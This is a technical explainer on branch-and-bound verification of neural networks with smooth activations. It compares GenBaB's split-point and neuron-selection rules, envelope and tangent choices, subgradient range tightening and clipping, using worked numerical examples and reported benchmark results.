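### How GenBaB splits a range

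VeriNet, SigBaB and the refinement method of Wu and colleagues all target S-shaped curves. GenBaB also handles GeLU and multi-input operations such as multiplication.

GenBaB follows the usual branch-and-bound loop, but each subproblem is a set of pre-activation ranges, and all subproblems share the same input box. To split a subproblem, GenBaB chooses a neuron j and a branching point p inside that neuron's range [lⱼ, uⱼ]. It makes two copies of the subproblem, replacing that range with [lⱼ, p] in one and [p, uⱼ] in the other. For each copy, it then draws new lines for neuron j and bounds h again.

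GenBaB processes many subproblems in parallel on a GPU. It keeps the pool of subproblems in main memory and loads one batch at a time, so the pool can be much larger than the GPU's memory.

Narrowing the range uses only part of the information in the cut. The condition zⱼ ≤ p also rules out some inputs, but the input box still contains them, and the lowest value of the linear bound may occur at one of them. GenBaB takes the condition into account with a Lagrange multiplier, a technique that Shi and colleagues adopt from earlier work on ReLU networks. In the half where zⱼ ≤ p, the difference zⱼ − p is never positive. For any multiplier β ≥ 0 it follows that

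h(x) ≥ h(x) + β(zⱼ(x) − p).

The verifier can therefore bound the right-hand side over the whole box and use the result as a lower bound on h in this half. During the backward pass, it adds β to the coefficient of zⱼ and subtracts βp from the constant. In the other half, where zⱼ ≥ p, it subtracts β(zⱼ − p) instead. A multiplier of 0 gives the ordinary bound, so the best multiplier never gives a worse bound. Each further cut has its own multiplier.

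The small network shows the effect. Suppose the verifier cuts z₁ at 0 and considers the half z₁ ≤ 0. It encloses the first sigmoid with the new lower line 0.4591 + 0.1904z₁ and keeps the old line 0.4727 + 0.2040z₂ for the second. Since z₁ = 2x and z₂ = −2x, adding the lines gives

h(x) ≥ −0.0182 − 0.0272x.

Over the whole box, the right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.0454. But z₁ = 2 at that point, which is outside this half. With β = 0.0136, adding βz₁ = 0.0272x cancels the slope and raises the bound to −0.0182.

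The bound is still negative, so this half needs a second cut, at z₂ = 0. The part with z₂ ≥ 0 has a lower bound of 0.0091. The part with z₂ ≤ 0 contains only the input x = 0, and the tangents to both curves at 0 give a bound of 0.05. The other half from the first cut, z₁ ≥ 0, needs no further cut if the verifier uses the line 0.4591 + 0.1904z₂ for the second sigmoid. The proof takes two pre-activation cuts and ends with three subproblems, whereas one input cut was enough in the first section.

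In some networks, one value is the input to several nonlinear operations. An LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, applies tanh to its memory value and also multiplies the memory value by another number. If a verifier treated each operation separately, it might overlook that a cut for one also helps the other. Shi and colleagues therefore cut the range of the value itself and redraw the bounds of every operation that uses it. For a product xy, the standard lower bound is

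xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

where l_x and l_y are the lower ends of the two ranges. Its error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which is at most the product of the two widths. Cutting the range of x in half therefore halves the largest possible error of this bound in each half, in addition to tightening the lines around tanh.

### Choosing the branching point

Shi and colleagues choose the branching point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines. Let L₁ and U₁ be the lower and upper lines on [l, p], and L₂ and U₂ those on [p, u]. GenBaB minimises

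P(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (U₁(z) − L₁(z)) dz + ∫ₚᵘ (U₂(z) − L₂(z)) dz.

All four lines change with p. If the value feeds several operations, GenBaB adds up their areas.

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones on three ranges. The areas are for a verifier that always draws the valid tangents that leave the least area.

| Function and range | Area without a cut | Cut at the midpoint | Cut halfway between the end-point outputs | Cut with the smallest area |
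|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid on [−2, 2] | 0.218 | 0.163 at p = 0 | 0.163 at p = 0 | 0.151 at p ≈ 1.2 or −1.2 |
| Sigmoid on [0, 4] | 0.559 | 0.124 at p = 2 | 0.198 at p ≈ 1.05 | 0.118 at p ≈ 1.8 |
| GeLU on [−1, 3] | 2.31 | 0.75 at p = 1 | – | 0.33 at p ≈ 0.28 |

For sigmoid, splitting at the midpoint is nearly as good as splitting at the best point. On [−2, 2], where the midpoint is also the inflection point, a cut near 1.2 leaves slightly less area than a cut at 0. VeriNet's rule does worse than the midpoint on [0, 4], because it leaves a long interval on the right where the curve still bends noticeably.

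The choice of split point matters more for GeLU, which bends most sharply at 0 and is almost straight beyond 2. Cutting [−1, 3] at its midpoint leaves the sharpest bend inside the left half. A cut near 0.28 divides the bend between the two pieces and leaves less than half as much area.

Minimising P during the search would slow down every cut, so GenBaB does it in advance. It lists the possible ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, tries branching points at the same spacing, and stores the best one for each range in a lookup table. During verification, it uses the entry for the closest range. If the table has no valid point, which can happen when a range extends beyond −5 or 5, GenBaB tries the midpoint.

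Preparing the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network, 55 for tanh and 82 for GeLU, and the user can reuse it for every property they check on that network. A table for a function of one variable takes up 4 megabytes. Multiplication needs a range for each factor, so its table takes up 800 megabytes even with a coarser step of 0.1.

The table is quick to use because it depends only on the activation function and the range, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect the property being verified. If a neuron's output has a positive coefficient, only its lower line affects the bound, yet P gives both lines equal weight. P also weights every part of the range equally, although the proof may be failing at one particular value. The refinement method of Wu and colleagues uses that value, but it requires a new calculation after every failed proof. GenBaB takes the property into account when choosing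 which neuron to split, not when choosing where to split it.

### Choosing the neuron

A network with four layers of 500 neurons offers up to 2,000 candidates for each cut. Computing the new bound for each of them would take far longer than making the cut itself. Shi and colleagues estimate the bounds with a score called BBPS, short for Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. For each half of a candidate neuron's range, the calculation has four steps:

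1. Draw the neuron's new lines over the shorter range.
2. Combine them with the coefficients stored from an earlier backward pass, which gives a bound of the form h(x) ≥ Azⱼ + c.
3. Replace zⱼ with a linear function of the inputs, using a lower bound on zⱼ if A is positive and an upper bound if A is negative.
4. Take the smallest value of the result over the input box.

Step 3 takes little work because the verifier already computed these linear functions at the start, when it used bound propagation to find the neuron's pre-activation range. BBPS can therefore go from the neuron to the inputs without passing through the layers in between.

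*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* introduced the BaBSR score for ReLU networks. Shi and colleagues extended it to other activations to compare it with BBPS. BaBSR also starts from Azⱼ + c, but goes back only one layer, writing zⱼ as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias bⱼ. It then drops every term that contains one of those outputs, leaving the constant Abⱼ + c.

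Dropping these terms can misrepresent a smooth neuron. One example is h = σ(z), where z has range [1, 3] and no bias, with a cut at 2. The lower line is the chord in each case.

| Lower bound on σ(z) | Before the cut | Half [1, 2] | Half [2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant only, as in BaBSR | 0.620 | 0.581 | 0.737 |
| Linear term included, as in BBPS | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.809 |
| True minimum | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

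The cut does not change the bound on the left half, because the old and new chords both start on the curve at z = 1. The new chord is steeper, so it has a smaller constant. That alone would worsen the bound by 0.039, but the chord's linear term makes up the difference. BBPS includes the linear term, so its value for the left half is correct. On the right half it underestimates the improvement, because step 4 uses the whole input box, where z can still be as low as 1.

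BBPS also suits a neuron that stays curved after a cut better than VeriNet's impact score does. The impact score measures the neuron's entire current error, whereas BBPS estimates the bound from the lines the neuron would have after the cut.

### What each choice contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the two choices on CIFAR-10 networks by adding them one at a time. The basic version of GenBaB chose neurons with the extended BaBSR score and always split at the midpoint. The second version replaced BaBSR with BBPS, and the third also used the optimised branching points. For each network, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify or for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. In the table, 4×100 means four layers of 100 neurons.

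| Network | Basic version | With BBPS | With BBPS and optimised points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4×100 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 4×500 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Sigmoid 6×100 | 44 | 63 | 64 |
| Sigmoid 6×200 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Tanh 4×100 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Tanh 6×100 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| GeLU 4×100 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU 4×200 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| GeLU 4×500 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

For the S-shaped activations, nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing a better neuron. Over the six sigmoid and tanh networks, BBPS adds 71 verified images, while the optimised points add only 4, and none on sigmoid 4×500 or tanh 6×100. This is consistent with the areas in the earlier table, where the midpoint was already close to the best cut for sigmoid.

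A poor choice of neuron can lose much of the benefit of branching. On sigmoid 4×100, the same verifier proved 28 images without branching and only 6 more with the basic version of branching. Choosing neurons with BBPS added another 23, with the same branching points and time limit.

The branching point matters more for GeLU. Over the three GeLU networks, BBPS adds 12 images and the optimised points add 17. On GeLU 4×500, however, the two refinements together gain nothing, because BBPS verifies 3 fewer images than the basic version and the optimised points only restore the total to 39. Branching itself still helps there, since the verifier proved only 27 images without it.

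These results do not test the branching points completely separately, because Shi and colleagues added them only after BBPS. Optimised points might help more or help less when the verifier chooses its neurons badly. Differences of one image also mean little, because the results cover only one trained network of each size and at most 100 images.

BBPS has a much smaller advantage over BaBSR on ReLU networks. Shi and colleagues tested a convolutional ReLU network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which BBPS verified 46.0% and BaBSR 45.6%. Recent ReLU verifiers usually add a backup score for neurons whose BaBSR score is close to 0, based on the height at which the upper line crosses the vertical axis. For ReLU, this height indicates how much a cut will tighten the relaxation. With the backup score, both methods verified 46.2%. The height doesn't generally indicate this for smooth activations, so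 BaBSR can't rely on the same correction.

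## The case for tightening ranges without branching on them

A proof with many splits can involve millions of subproblems. On the third view, a verifier can get much of the benefit of a split inside a single subproblem, by choosing better bounding lines or proving narrower pre-activation ranges. If it still has to branch, it can branch on the inputs alone.

### Choosing tangent points for the final bound

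The lines that fit one neuron most closely don't necessarily give the best bound on h, so Shi and colleagues adjust each tangent point to raise the final bound.

For GeLU on a range with l < 0 < u, the chord above the curve is fixed, so only the tangent below it can move. Its tangent point α can lie anywhere from α₁ to α₂, the points where the tangent passes through the left and right ends of the curve:

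GeLU(α₁) + GeLU′(α₁)(l − α₁) = GeLU(l)
GeLU(α₂) + GeLU′(α₂)(u − α₂) = GeLU(u)

If an end point lies between −√2 and √2, where GeLU is convex, the limit on that side is the end point. Otherwise the verifier finds the limit by binary search. On [−3, 3] the limits are about −0.98 and 0.98, so the slope of the lower line can be anything from −0.08 to 1.08.

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the choice of tangent point. Take h(x) = GeLU(3x) + 0.2 with x between −1 and 1, which has a true minimum of 0.03. The tangent at 3x = 0 leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower bounding lines, but it gives a lower bound of −1.3. The tangent at 3x = −0.75, the curve's lowest point, is flat and gives 0.03, which proves that h is positive without a split. If the network also subtracted 3x from its output, the flat tangent would give −2.97, and the best tangent point would be 3x = 0.75.

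A verifier can search for good tangent points by gradient ascent on the final bound, adjusting all neurons together. It can stop after any number of steps, because every point in the interval gives a sound bound. The same approach works for S-shaped functions. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], the lower line can be tangent to the curve at any point from −2 to −0.92.

### Relaxing a weighted sum and its activation together

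The verifier's lines enclose the activation as a function of one number, the pre-activation, however well they are chosen. But the neuron's output depends on several inputs, and the range [l, u] doesn't include information about which combinations of them produce a given pre-activation. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) instead derives the concave envelope of σ(w·x + b) over the whole box of inputs.

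Their example is a sigmoid neuron with weights 10 and 5, bias −10 and two inputs between 0 and 1, so its pre-activation range is [−10, 5]. Over that range, the concave envelope of sigmoid alone is a straight line from −10 to about 2.44, where it joins the curve. At the input (1, 0) the pre-activation is 0 and the neuron returns 0.5, but the line gives an upper bound of 0.739. A bound on the neuron as a function of both inputs can be exact there, because (1, 0) is a corner of the input box and does not lie between any two other inputs.

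The calculation starts by flipping and rescaling the inputs so that every weight is positive and every input runs from 0 to 1. The smallest pre-activation is then b, at the origin. Let t be the point where the straight part of the one-dimensional envelope meets the curve. To find the envelope at an input x:

1. If w·x + b ≥ t, return the neuron's own output.
2. Otherwise, follow the ray from the origin through x to the point y where it leaves the box. If w·y + b ≥ t, return the height of the straight line at w·x + b.
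3. If w·y + b < t, some input i equals 1 at y. Find the envelope E(y) on the face of the box where input i is fixed at 1, and return σ(b) + xᵢ(E(y) − σ(b)).

Step 3 repeats the procedure with one input fewer, so a neuron with n inputs needs at most n one-dimensional envelopes.

At x = (0.5, 0.1), for instance, the ray leaves the box at (1, 0.2), where the pre-activation is 1 and the envelope is σ(1) = 0.731. The envelope of the whole neuron at x is half of this, about 0.366. The envelope of sigmoid alone gives 0.407, and the neuron's true output is only 0.011. Treating the neuron as a whole therefore helps much less here than at the corner.

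The convex envelope follows by symmetry for S-shaped functions. Carrasco and Muñoz list sigmoid and tanh among their activations but not GeLU, which has the required shape only on ranges that contain at most one of its inflection points.

### Narrowing a range with subgradients

The third method narrows the range itself, using the McCormick relaxations that MAiNGO builds for every intermediate quantity in the network. Each relaxation has a lower and an upper function. A subgradient at a chosen input gives the slope of a plane that touches the lower function there and never rises above it, or touches the upper function and never falls below it. The lowest value of the lower plane over the input box is a lower bound on the quantity, and the highest value of the upper plane is an upper bound. The solver keeps either bound if it is tighter than the one from interval arithmetic.

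Suppose a second-layer neuron receives the pre-activation σ(2x) + σ(−2x), with x between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives the range [0.238, 1.762]. Linear bounds on each sigmoid give a tighter range. The two lower bounds have opposite slopes in x, so their sum is constant at 0.945, and the upper bounds likewise sum to 1.055. This reduces the width of the range from 1.52 to 0.11 without branching, and any smooth activation is almost linear over such a short interval.

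There is nothing to gain in the first layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact.

### Tests on the peaks function

In *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks*, Witte, Lüthje and colleagues tested whole-neuron envelopes and subgradient tightening in MAiNGO, which branches only on the inputs. They trained tanh networks to imitate the peaks function, a standard test function of two inputs with several local minima, then searched for each network's minimum to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. One series of networks had 1 to 6 hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the other had 2 hidden layers of 5 to 60 neurons. They trained each design ten times from different random starting weights and solved each resulting problem five times.

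Without subgradient tightening, the whole-neuron envelope was slightly better than separate envelopes for the weighted sum and tanh. With 6 hidden layers, it reduced the number of iterations by 3.4% and the running time by 9.7% on average. With 2 layers of 60 neurons, it reduced the running time by 34%, although the number of iterations changed by no more than 1%. Most of that saving must come from processing each box faster, since tighter bounds would have left fewer boxes.

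The whole-neuron envelope gains little in deep networks because the pre-activation ranges widen from layer to layer. Tanh is almost flat at both ends of a wide range, so both relaxations become loose and nearly horizontal. In a network with three hidden layers, the two relaxations differed by less than 1% over the full input box, and only near its boundary. The difference became visible again when the box shrank to [−0.1, 0.1] in each input.

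Subgradient tightening had a much larger effect. For the deepest networks, it reduced iterations and running time by up to two orders of magnitude. With tightening, the separate envelopes needed fewer iterations and less time than the whole-neuron envelope, the reverse of the ranking without it.

This is because separate envelopes leave a pre-activation range for the solver to narrow. In the example above, the solver replaces [0.238, 1.762] with [0.945, 1.055] before it draws the envelope of the second-layer activation, so that neuron's bounds improve immediately. The whole-neuron formula has no such step. It computes the pre-activation range from a box that allows each sigmoid to vary independently between 0.119 and 0.881. Tightening can still narrow the range of the neuron's output, but this helps only the later layers.

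Results were similar on three engineering problems. In the fermentation problem of Schweidtmann and Mitsos, all versions performed about equally. In their compressor problem, the whole-neuron envelope needed about 26% more iterations than the separate envelopes once both used tightening. The largest problem was a Carnot battery, which stores electricity as heat, modelled with 18 networks. MAiNGO could solve it within two hours only with tightening, and the whole-neuron envelope then needed 7.2% more iterations and 9.1% more time than the separate envelopes.

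The networks are all small, and the peaks function has only two inputs. The experiments are good evidence that narrower ranges can replace a lot of input splitting in a deep tanh network, but they don't test whether this holds with thousands of inputs. Witte and colleagues suggest building the narrowed pre-activation range into the whole-neuron envelope, which might combine the advantages of both.

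### Bounds with several pieces

Letting a bound bend in more than one place can also improve it inside one subproblem. *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (Zha, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) bounds a function of n inputs by a sum of n functions, each depending on one input. These functions can rise and fall several times, but the minimum of their sum is easy to find because the solver can minimise each one separately. With two inputs and 16 segments for each, the bound has 32 segments, whereas cutting the input box along the same lines would create 256 boxes.

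A sum of this kind cannot represent interactions between inputs. When Zha and colleagues bounded a function with a high peak at (4, 4), their upper bound also had false peaks near (1, 4) and (4, 1). That bound was still tighter overall than the McCormick relaxation.

Zha and colleagues also tested a network with four hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, trained on the peaks function. On the full input box, the McCormick relaxation's error was more than twice that of the new bounds. But the new bounds took between 1,390 and 5,750 microseconds to compute, compared with 181 for a McCormick relaxation with subgradients at a single input. They leave tests inside branch-and-bound to future work, so it is unclear whether the tighter bounds would reduce the number of subproblems enough to justify the extra time.

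### Clipping with constraints the verifier already has

Once branching has begun, the verifier has more information for narrowing ranges. Suppose bound propagation gives h(x) ≥ a·x + c on some input box. The property already holds wherever a·x + c is positive, so only the part of the box where a·x + c ≤ 0 needs more work. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses such constraints in two ways.

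Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains the unproved part. For a coordinate i with aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

(−c − Σ min aⱼxⱼ) / aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other coordinates and each minimum is over that coordinate's interval. The old limit stays if it is lower. A negative aᵢ gives a new lower limit in the same way. The verifier then recomputes the pre-activation ranges over the smaller box from linear bounds that it has already stored. For one network with over 6,000 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for running bound propagation again.

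Complete clipping applies the constraint to individual neurons. If a neuron's pre-activation is at least g·x + d, its lower limit becomes the largest value over β ≥ 0 of

min over the box of (g + βa)·x + d + βc.

GenBaB uses the same kind of multiplier to improve the output bound, while complete clipping uses it to narrow ranges inside the network. With one constraint, the best multiplier β is either 0 or a value at which a coefficient of g + βa becomes zero, so the verifier can find it by sorting. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round for this procedure and 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations.

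Relaxed and complete clipping can give quite different ranges for the same neuron. Suppose two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the output bound is x₁ + x₂ + 0.5. Relaxed clipping lowers the upper limit of both inputs to 0.5. For a neuron with pre-activation −x₁ − x₂, this raises the lower limit from −2 to −1. Complete clipping uses the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5, which holds in the unproved part, and raises the same lower limit to 0.5.

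The table compares the two methods on three benchmarks with input splitting. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for tasks inside computer systems. The times cover all properties the verifier proved, and the last column is for both methods combined.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142 million subproblems, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
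| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million subproblems, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million subproblems, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, cutting their number by 96% on lsnc, but it is the fastest only there. On nn4sys it takes almost twice as long as no clipping, because the extra work on each subproblem outweighs the small further reduction in their number. On harder control problems, the extra work saved time. Without clipping, the verifier timed out after three days on one quadrotor model, but it finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

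Clipping also works with pre-activation splitting. After a cut at p, it narrows the ranges of other neurons using the kind of linear condition on the inputs that VeriNet passes to a linear programming solver.

This argument does not depend on the activation function or on the value of p, but most of the evidence comes from ReLU networks. The only non-ReLU network that Zhou and colleagues name in their main results is a small vision transformer, an image classifier that contains softmax, a smooth function of several inputs. On this network, clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time. The gains on sigmoid, tanh or GeLU networks could be smaller, because the verifier selects neurons for complete clipping with a measure like BaBSR's backup score, which is a poor guide for smooth activations.

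### Why some branching remains

One input cut is enough to verify the network σ(2x) + σ(−2x) − 0.95, but none of these methods can verify it except a bound with several pieces. Exact envelopes give the same lower bound as straight lines, so no choice of tangent points can raise it. Each neuron has only one input, so a whole-neuron envelope is the same as the envelope of sigmoid alone. The pre-activation ranges are already exact, so they cannot be tightened. Clipping removes nothing because the output bound is the same negative number everywhere.

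The same obstacle can arise in any network with curved activations. Zha and colleagues prove that on a convex or concave stretch of a smooth function from l to u, the error of a tangent is at most (L/2)(u − l)² and the error of a chord is at most three times as much, where L limits how fast the slope changes. The error is therefore guaranteed to vanish only as the range shrinks to a point, and no bounding method can make a range narrower than the values the neuron takes. To narrow it further, the verifier has to split either the inputs or the range.

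In practice, tightening still leaves much branching to do. Even with subgradient tightening, MAiNGO needed more than 100,000 iterations on the Carnot battery problem. On a GeLU image classifier, Shi and colleagues verified 24 images with optimised lines alone and 74 once they added pre-activation splitting.

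## How much one split tightens the relaxation

Splitting tightens the relaxation because a smooth curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. The second derivative of the activation function determines how quickly the error of this linear approximation falls. How much one split improves the output bound also depends on how the verifier handles the neurons it did not split.

### Halving a range quarters the error limit

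Let f be the activation function, and suppose that its second derivative stays between −M and M on a range [l, u] of width w. The function f(z) + (M/2)z² then has a second derivative of at least 0, so it is convex and lies on or below its own chord. The chord of z² exceeds z² by (z − l)(u − z). Moving the quadratic terms to one side leaves

f(z) − chord(z) ≤ (M/2)(z − l)(u − z).

The function f(z) − (M/2)z² is concave, so the same argument bounds the error in the other direction. The product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4, so the chord differs from the curve by at most Mw²/8. Halving the range divides this bound by four.

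A tangent that touches the curve at t departs from it by at most (M/2)(z − t)². Over the whole range, the departure is at most Mw²/8 if t is the midpoint, the same limit as for the chord, but it can be up to four times as large if t is an end point. Where the curve is convex or concave over the whole range, the chord's error limit is largest in the middle and the midpoint tangent's is largest at the ends. The two limits add up to exactly Mw²/8 at every z, so the gap between the chord and the midpoint tangent is never more than Mw²/8.

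| Function | Second derivative | Largest size M | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) | 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096 | z ≈ ±1.32 |
| Tanh | −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)) | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770 | z ≈ ±0.66 |
| GeLU | φ(z)(2 − z²) | 2φ(0) ≈ 0.798 | z = 0 |

Tanh's value is eight times sigmoid's because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. This does not make tanh networks harder to verify, because rewriting a sigmoid neuron as a tanh neuron halves both its pre-activation range and its outgoing weight, which cancels the factor of eight. GeLU's curvature is concentrated around 0. Beyond √2 on either side, its second derivative is at most 0.108 in absolute value, so a range there needs far fewer cuts than one of the same width around 0.

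The rule gives an upper limit on the error, and on wide ranges the actual error can fall much more slowly than that limit. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], a cut at 0 reduces the limit from 0.192 to 0.048, but the chord's actual error stays at 0.041 because the chords of the two halves lie on the same straight line as the original chord. On [−10, 10], a cut at 0 reduces the relaxation gap from 0.48 to 0.30, still well above a quarter of its original size. Each cut reduces the error to about a quarter once the ranges are short enough for the second derivative to be nearly constant.

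That rate matters in a long search. Witte and colleagues list fast convergence alongside tightness and low computation time as requirements for a relaxation, because slow convergence leads to the cluster effect, in which a solver accumulates many small boxes around a minimum. If h rises by about cr² at a distance r from its minimum, and the bound on a box of width w is wrong by at most Kw², the solver can discard boxes farther than about w√(K/c) from the minimum. The remaining boxes lie within a fixed number of box widths of the minimum, however small the boxes become. If the error were Kw instead, that distance would be √(Kw/c), which is a growing number of box widths as w shrinks.

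### One cut in a network with two GeLU neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows the difference between the two kinds of split. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two GeLU neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x and z₂ = x. The output, GeLU(z₁) − GeLU(z₂), is always 0, and the verifier has to prove that it stays below 0.1. The verifier relaxes the two neurons separately, so it does not use the fact that their outputs cancel.

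Because the task is to find an upper bound, the verifier needs an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second. GeLU is convex on [−1, 1], so the upper line is the chord and any tangent is a valid lower line. With GeLU(−1) = −0.1587 and GeLU(1) = 0.8413, the lines are

chord for the first neuron: 0.3413 + 0.5z₁
tangent at 0 for the second neuron: 0.5z₂.

Replacing z₁ and z₂ by x and subtracting gives an upper bound of 0.3413 for every x, so the proof fails. No other pair of valid lines does better, because at x = 0 any line above both ends of the curve is at least 0.3413 and any line below the curve is at most 0.

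Now the verifier bisects the input at 0 and recomputes both ranges. In the right half, x lies in [0, 1] and so do z₁ and z₂. The chord runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0.8413), and the verifier puts the tangent at the midpoint, 0.5:

chord: 0.8413z₁
tangent: −0.0880 + 0.8675z₂
difference: 0.0880 − 0.0262x.

On [0, 1] the difference is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.088. In the left half, the chord is 0.1587z₁ and the tangent at −0.5 is −0.0880 + 0.1325z₂. Their difference is 0.0880 + 0.0262x, which is also at most 0.088. The difference is below 0.1 on both halves, so a single input split completes the proof.

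The curvature rule predicts this result without any lines. Both neurons have the same range, on which GeLU is convex, so the difference between the chord and the midpoint tangent is at most Mw²/8. For w = 1 that is 0.0997, just below the required 0.1. Further bisections come closer and closer to the predicted limit:

| Width of each input interval | Limit Mw²/8 | Largest bound over all intervals |
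|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3989 | 0.3413 |
| 1 | 0.0997 | 0.0880 |
| 1/2 | 0.0249 | 0.0242 |
| 1/4 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |

All of the improvement comes from recomputing the ranges. If the verifier bisected the input but kept the old ranges and lines, the difference would still be 0.3413 at every x, and further bisection would not improve the bound.

Suppose the verifier instead splits the first neuron's range at 0 and leaves everything else as it was. In the half with z₁ in [0, 1], the first neuron has the new chord, 0.8413z₁, and the second neuron keeps its tangent at 0. The difference is

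0.8413x − 0.5x = 0.3413x.

The input box is still [−1, 1], so the bound stays at 0.3413 after the split. Enforcing z₁ ≥ 0 does not lower it, because the largest value occurs at x = 1, which satisfies the condition. The other half gives −0.3413x, which has the same maximum at x = −1.

Moving the second neuron's tangent to 0.5, which is also valid over its unchanged range of [−1, 1], changes the result. The difference is again 0.0880 − 0.0262x, as after the input cut, but the verifier must now consider every x from −1 to 1. The maximum is 0.114, at x = −1, so the proof narrowly fails. That input lies outside this half because it makes z₁ negative. A verifier can exclude it with a Lagrange multiplier, as GenBaB does. Adding 0.0262z₁ never lowers the difference where z₁ ≥ 0, and it cancels the slope, leaving 0.088. In the other half, a tangent at −0.5 gives the same values, 0.114 without the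 multiplier and 0.088 with it.

A better tangent makes the condition z₁ ≥ 0 unnecessary. The tangent at 0.458 is parallel to the new chord, so the difference is 0.075 at every x in [−1, 1], which is enough to prove the half. No other tangent gives a better bound after the input cut. The table lists the results for the half with x ≥ 0.

| Cut | Chord of first neuron | Tangent of second neuron | Condition x ≥ 0 | Upper bound |
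|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | over [−1, 1] | at 0 | – | 0.341 |
| Input, old lines kept | over [−1, 1] | at 0 | used | 0.341 |
| Input, ranges recomputed | over [0, 1] | at 0.5 | used | 0.088 |
| First neuron | over [0, 1] | at 0 | ignored or used | 0.341 |
| First neuron | over [0, 1] | at 0.5 | ignored | 0.114 |
| First neuron | over [0, 1] | at 0.5 | used | 0.088 |
| First neuron | over [0, 1] | at 0.458 | ignored | 0.075 |

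Splitting the second neuron would have been a poor choice, even though the two neurons have the same range and equally large coefficients. Both halves would include x = 0. The first neuron would keep the range [−1, 1], so its upper line would still have a height of at least 0.3413 at that point, and the second neuron's lower line cannot be above 0 there. The bound would therefore remain at 0.341 or worse, whatever lines the verifier drew and whether or not it enforced the condition.

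### How a split reaches the other neurons

A pre-activation split directly changes the lines of one neuron. It can also improve the relaxation of other neurons if the verifier re-optimises their lines, enforces the new condition on the inputs, or recomputes their ranges.

Re-optimising a line helps only where the verifier can choose the line. In the example, it could move the second neuron's tangent, but the range fixes the first neuron's chord. The range also fixes the upper line of every GeLU neuron with l < 0 < u, so re-optimising doesn't help with neurons that enter the bound through their upper lines until their ranges shrink.

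Enforcing the condition helps only if the linear bound has its worst value at an input that violates the condition. With the second tangent at 0, the worst input was x = 1, which was inside the half, so enforcing the condition had no effect. Moving the tangent to 0.5 put the worst input outside the half, and the proof then succeeded only when the condition was enforced.

Experiments with ReLU networks suggest that the conditions are often valuable. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the multipliers that GenBaB later adopted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues switched off the optimisation of the multipliers and of the lines' slopes in turn on three CIFAR-10 networks, and found that the multipliers mattered more. On the deepest of the three, their verifier needed an average of 205 branches per property with the BaBSR score. An earlier verifier that split neurons without enforcing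 the conditions needed 2,455, although the two tools also differ in how they optimise the pre-activation ranges. In the GeLU example, the tangent matters more than the condition, since a good tangent is enough by itself and the condition is not. That example uses only one tiny network, so it cannot show which usually matters more with smooth activations.

Recomputed ranges have the widest effect, but after a neuron split they need the condition as well. The input box has not changed, so running the original calculation again would return the same range for every neuron in the split neuron's layer and in earlier layers. Only later layers could gain, from the split neuron's tighter lines. To narrow the range of z₂ in the half with z₁ ≥ 0, the verifier can subtract a multiple of z₁:

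z₂ ≥ z₂ − βz₁ = (1 − β)x for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the range of z₂ shrinks to [0, 1], and the neuron split gives the same ranges as the input split. With the same step, a single neuron split would be enough to prove that the sigmoid network σ(2x) + σ(−2x) − 0.95 from the first section is positive, with a lower bound of 0.0091 in each half.

The gain from a split depends on how closely the neurons are related. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, one neuron has pre-activation x + y, and another neuron's split adds the condition x − y ≥ 0. Plain bound propagation cannot use this condition, but the condition would not narrow the range of x + y anyway, because x = y = 1 and x = y = −1 both satisfy it and give the extreme values 2 and −2. The condition does help for a neuron with pre-activation x − 2y. This equals (x − y)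 − y, which is at least −y and therefore at least −1, so the lower limit rises from −3 to −1.

### The cost of recomputing ranges

GenBaB adjusts lines and enforces conditions, but during the search it updates only the range of the neuron it has just split. Shi and colleagues take this rule from Wang and colleagues, who found that computing all the ranges for every subproblem took too much computation time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the old ranges are looser, but say that the faster search more than compensates for this on most networks.

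The rule also lets GenBaB score candidate neurons from stored coefficients, and it keeps the memory needed to bound each subproblem on the order of what one ordinary pass through the network uses.

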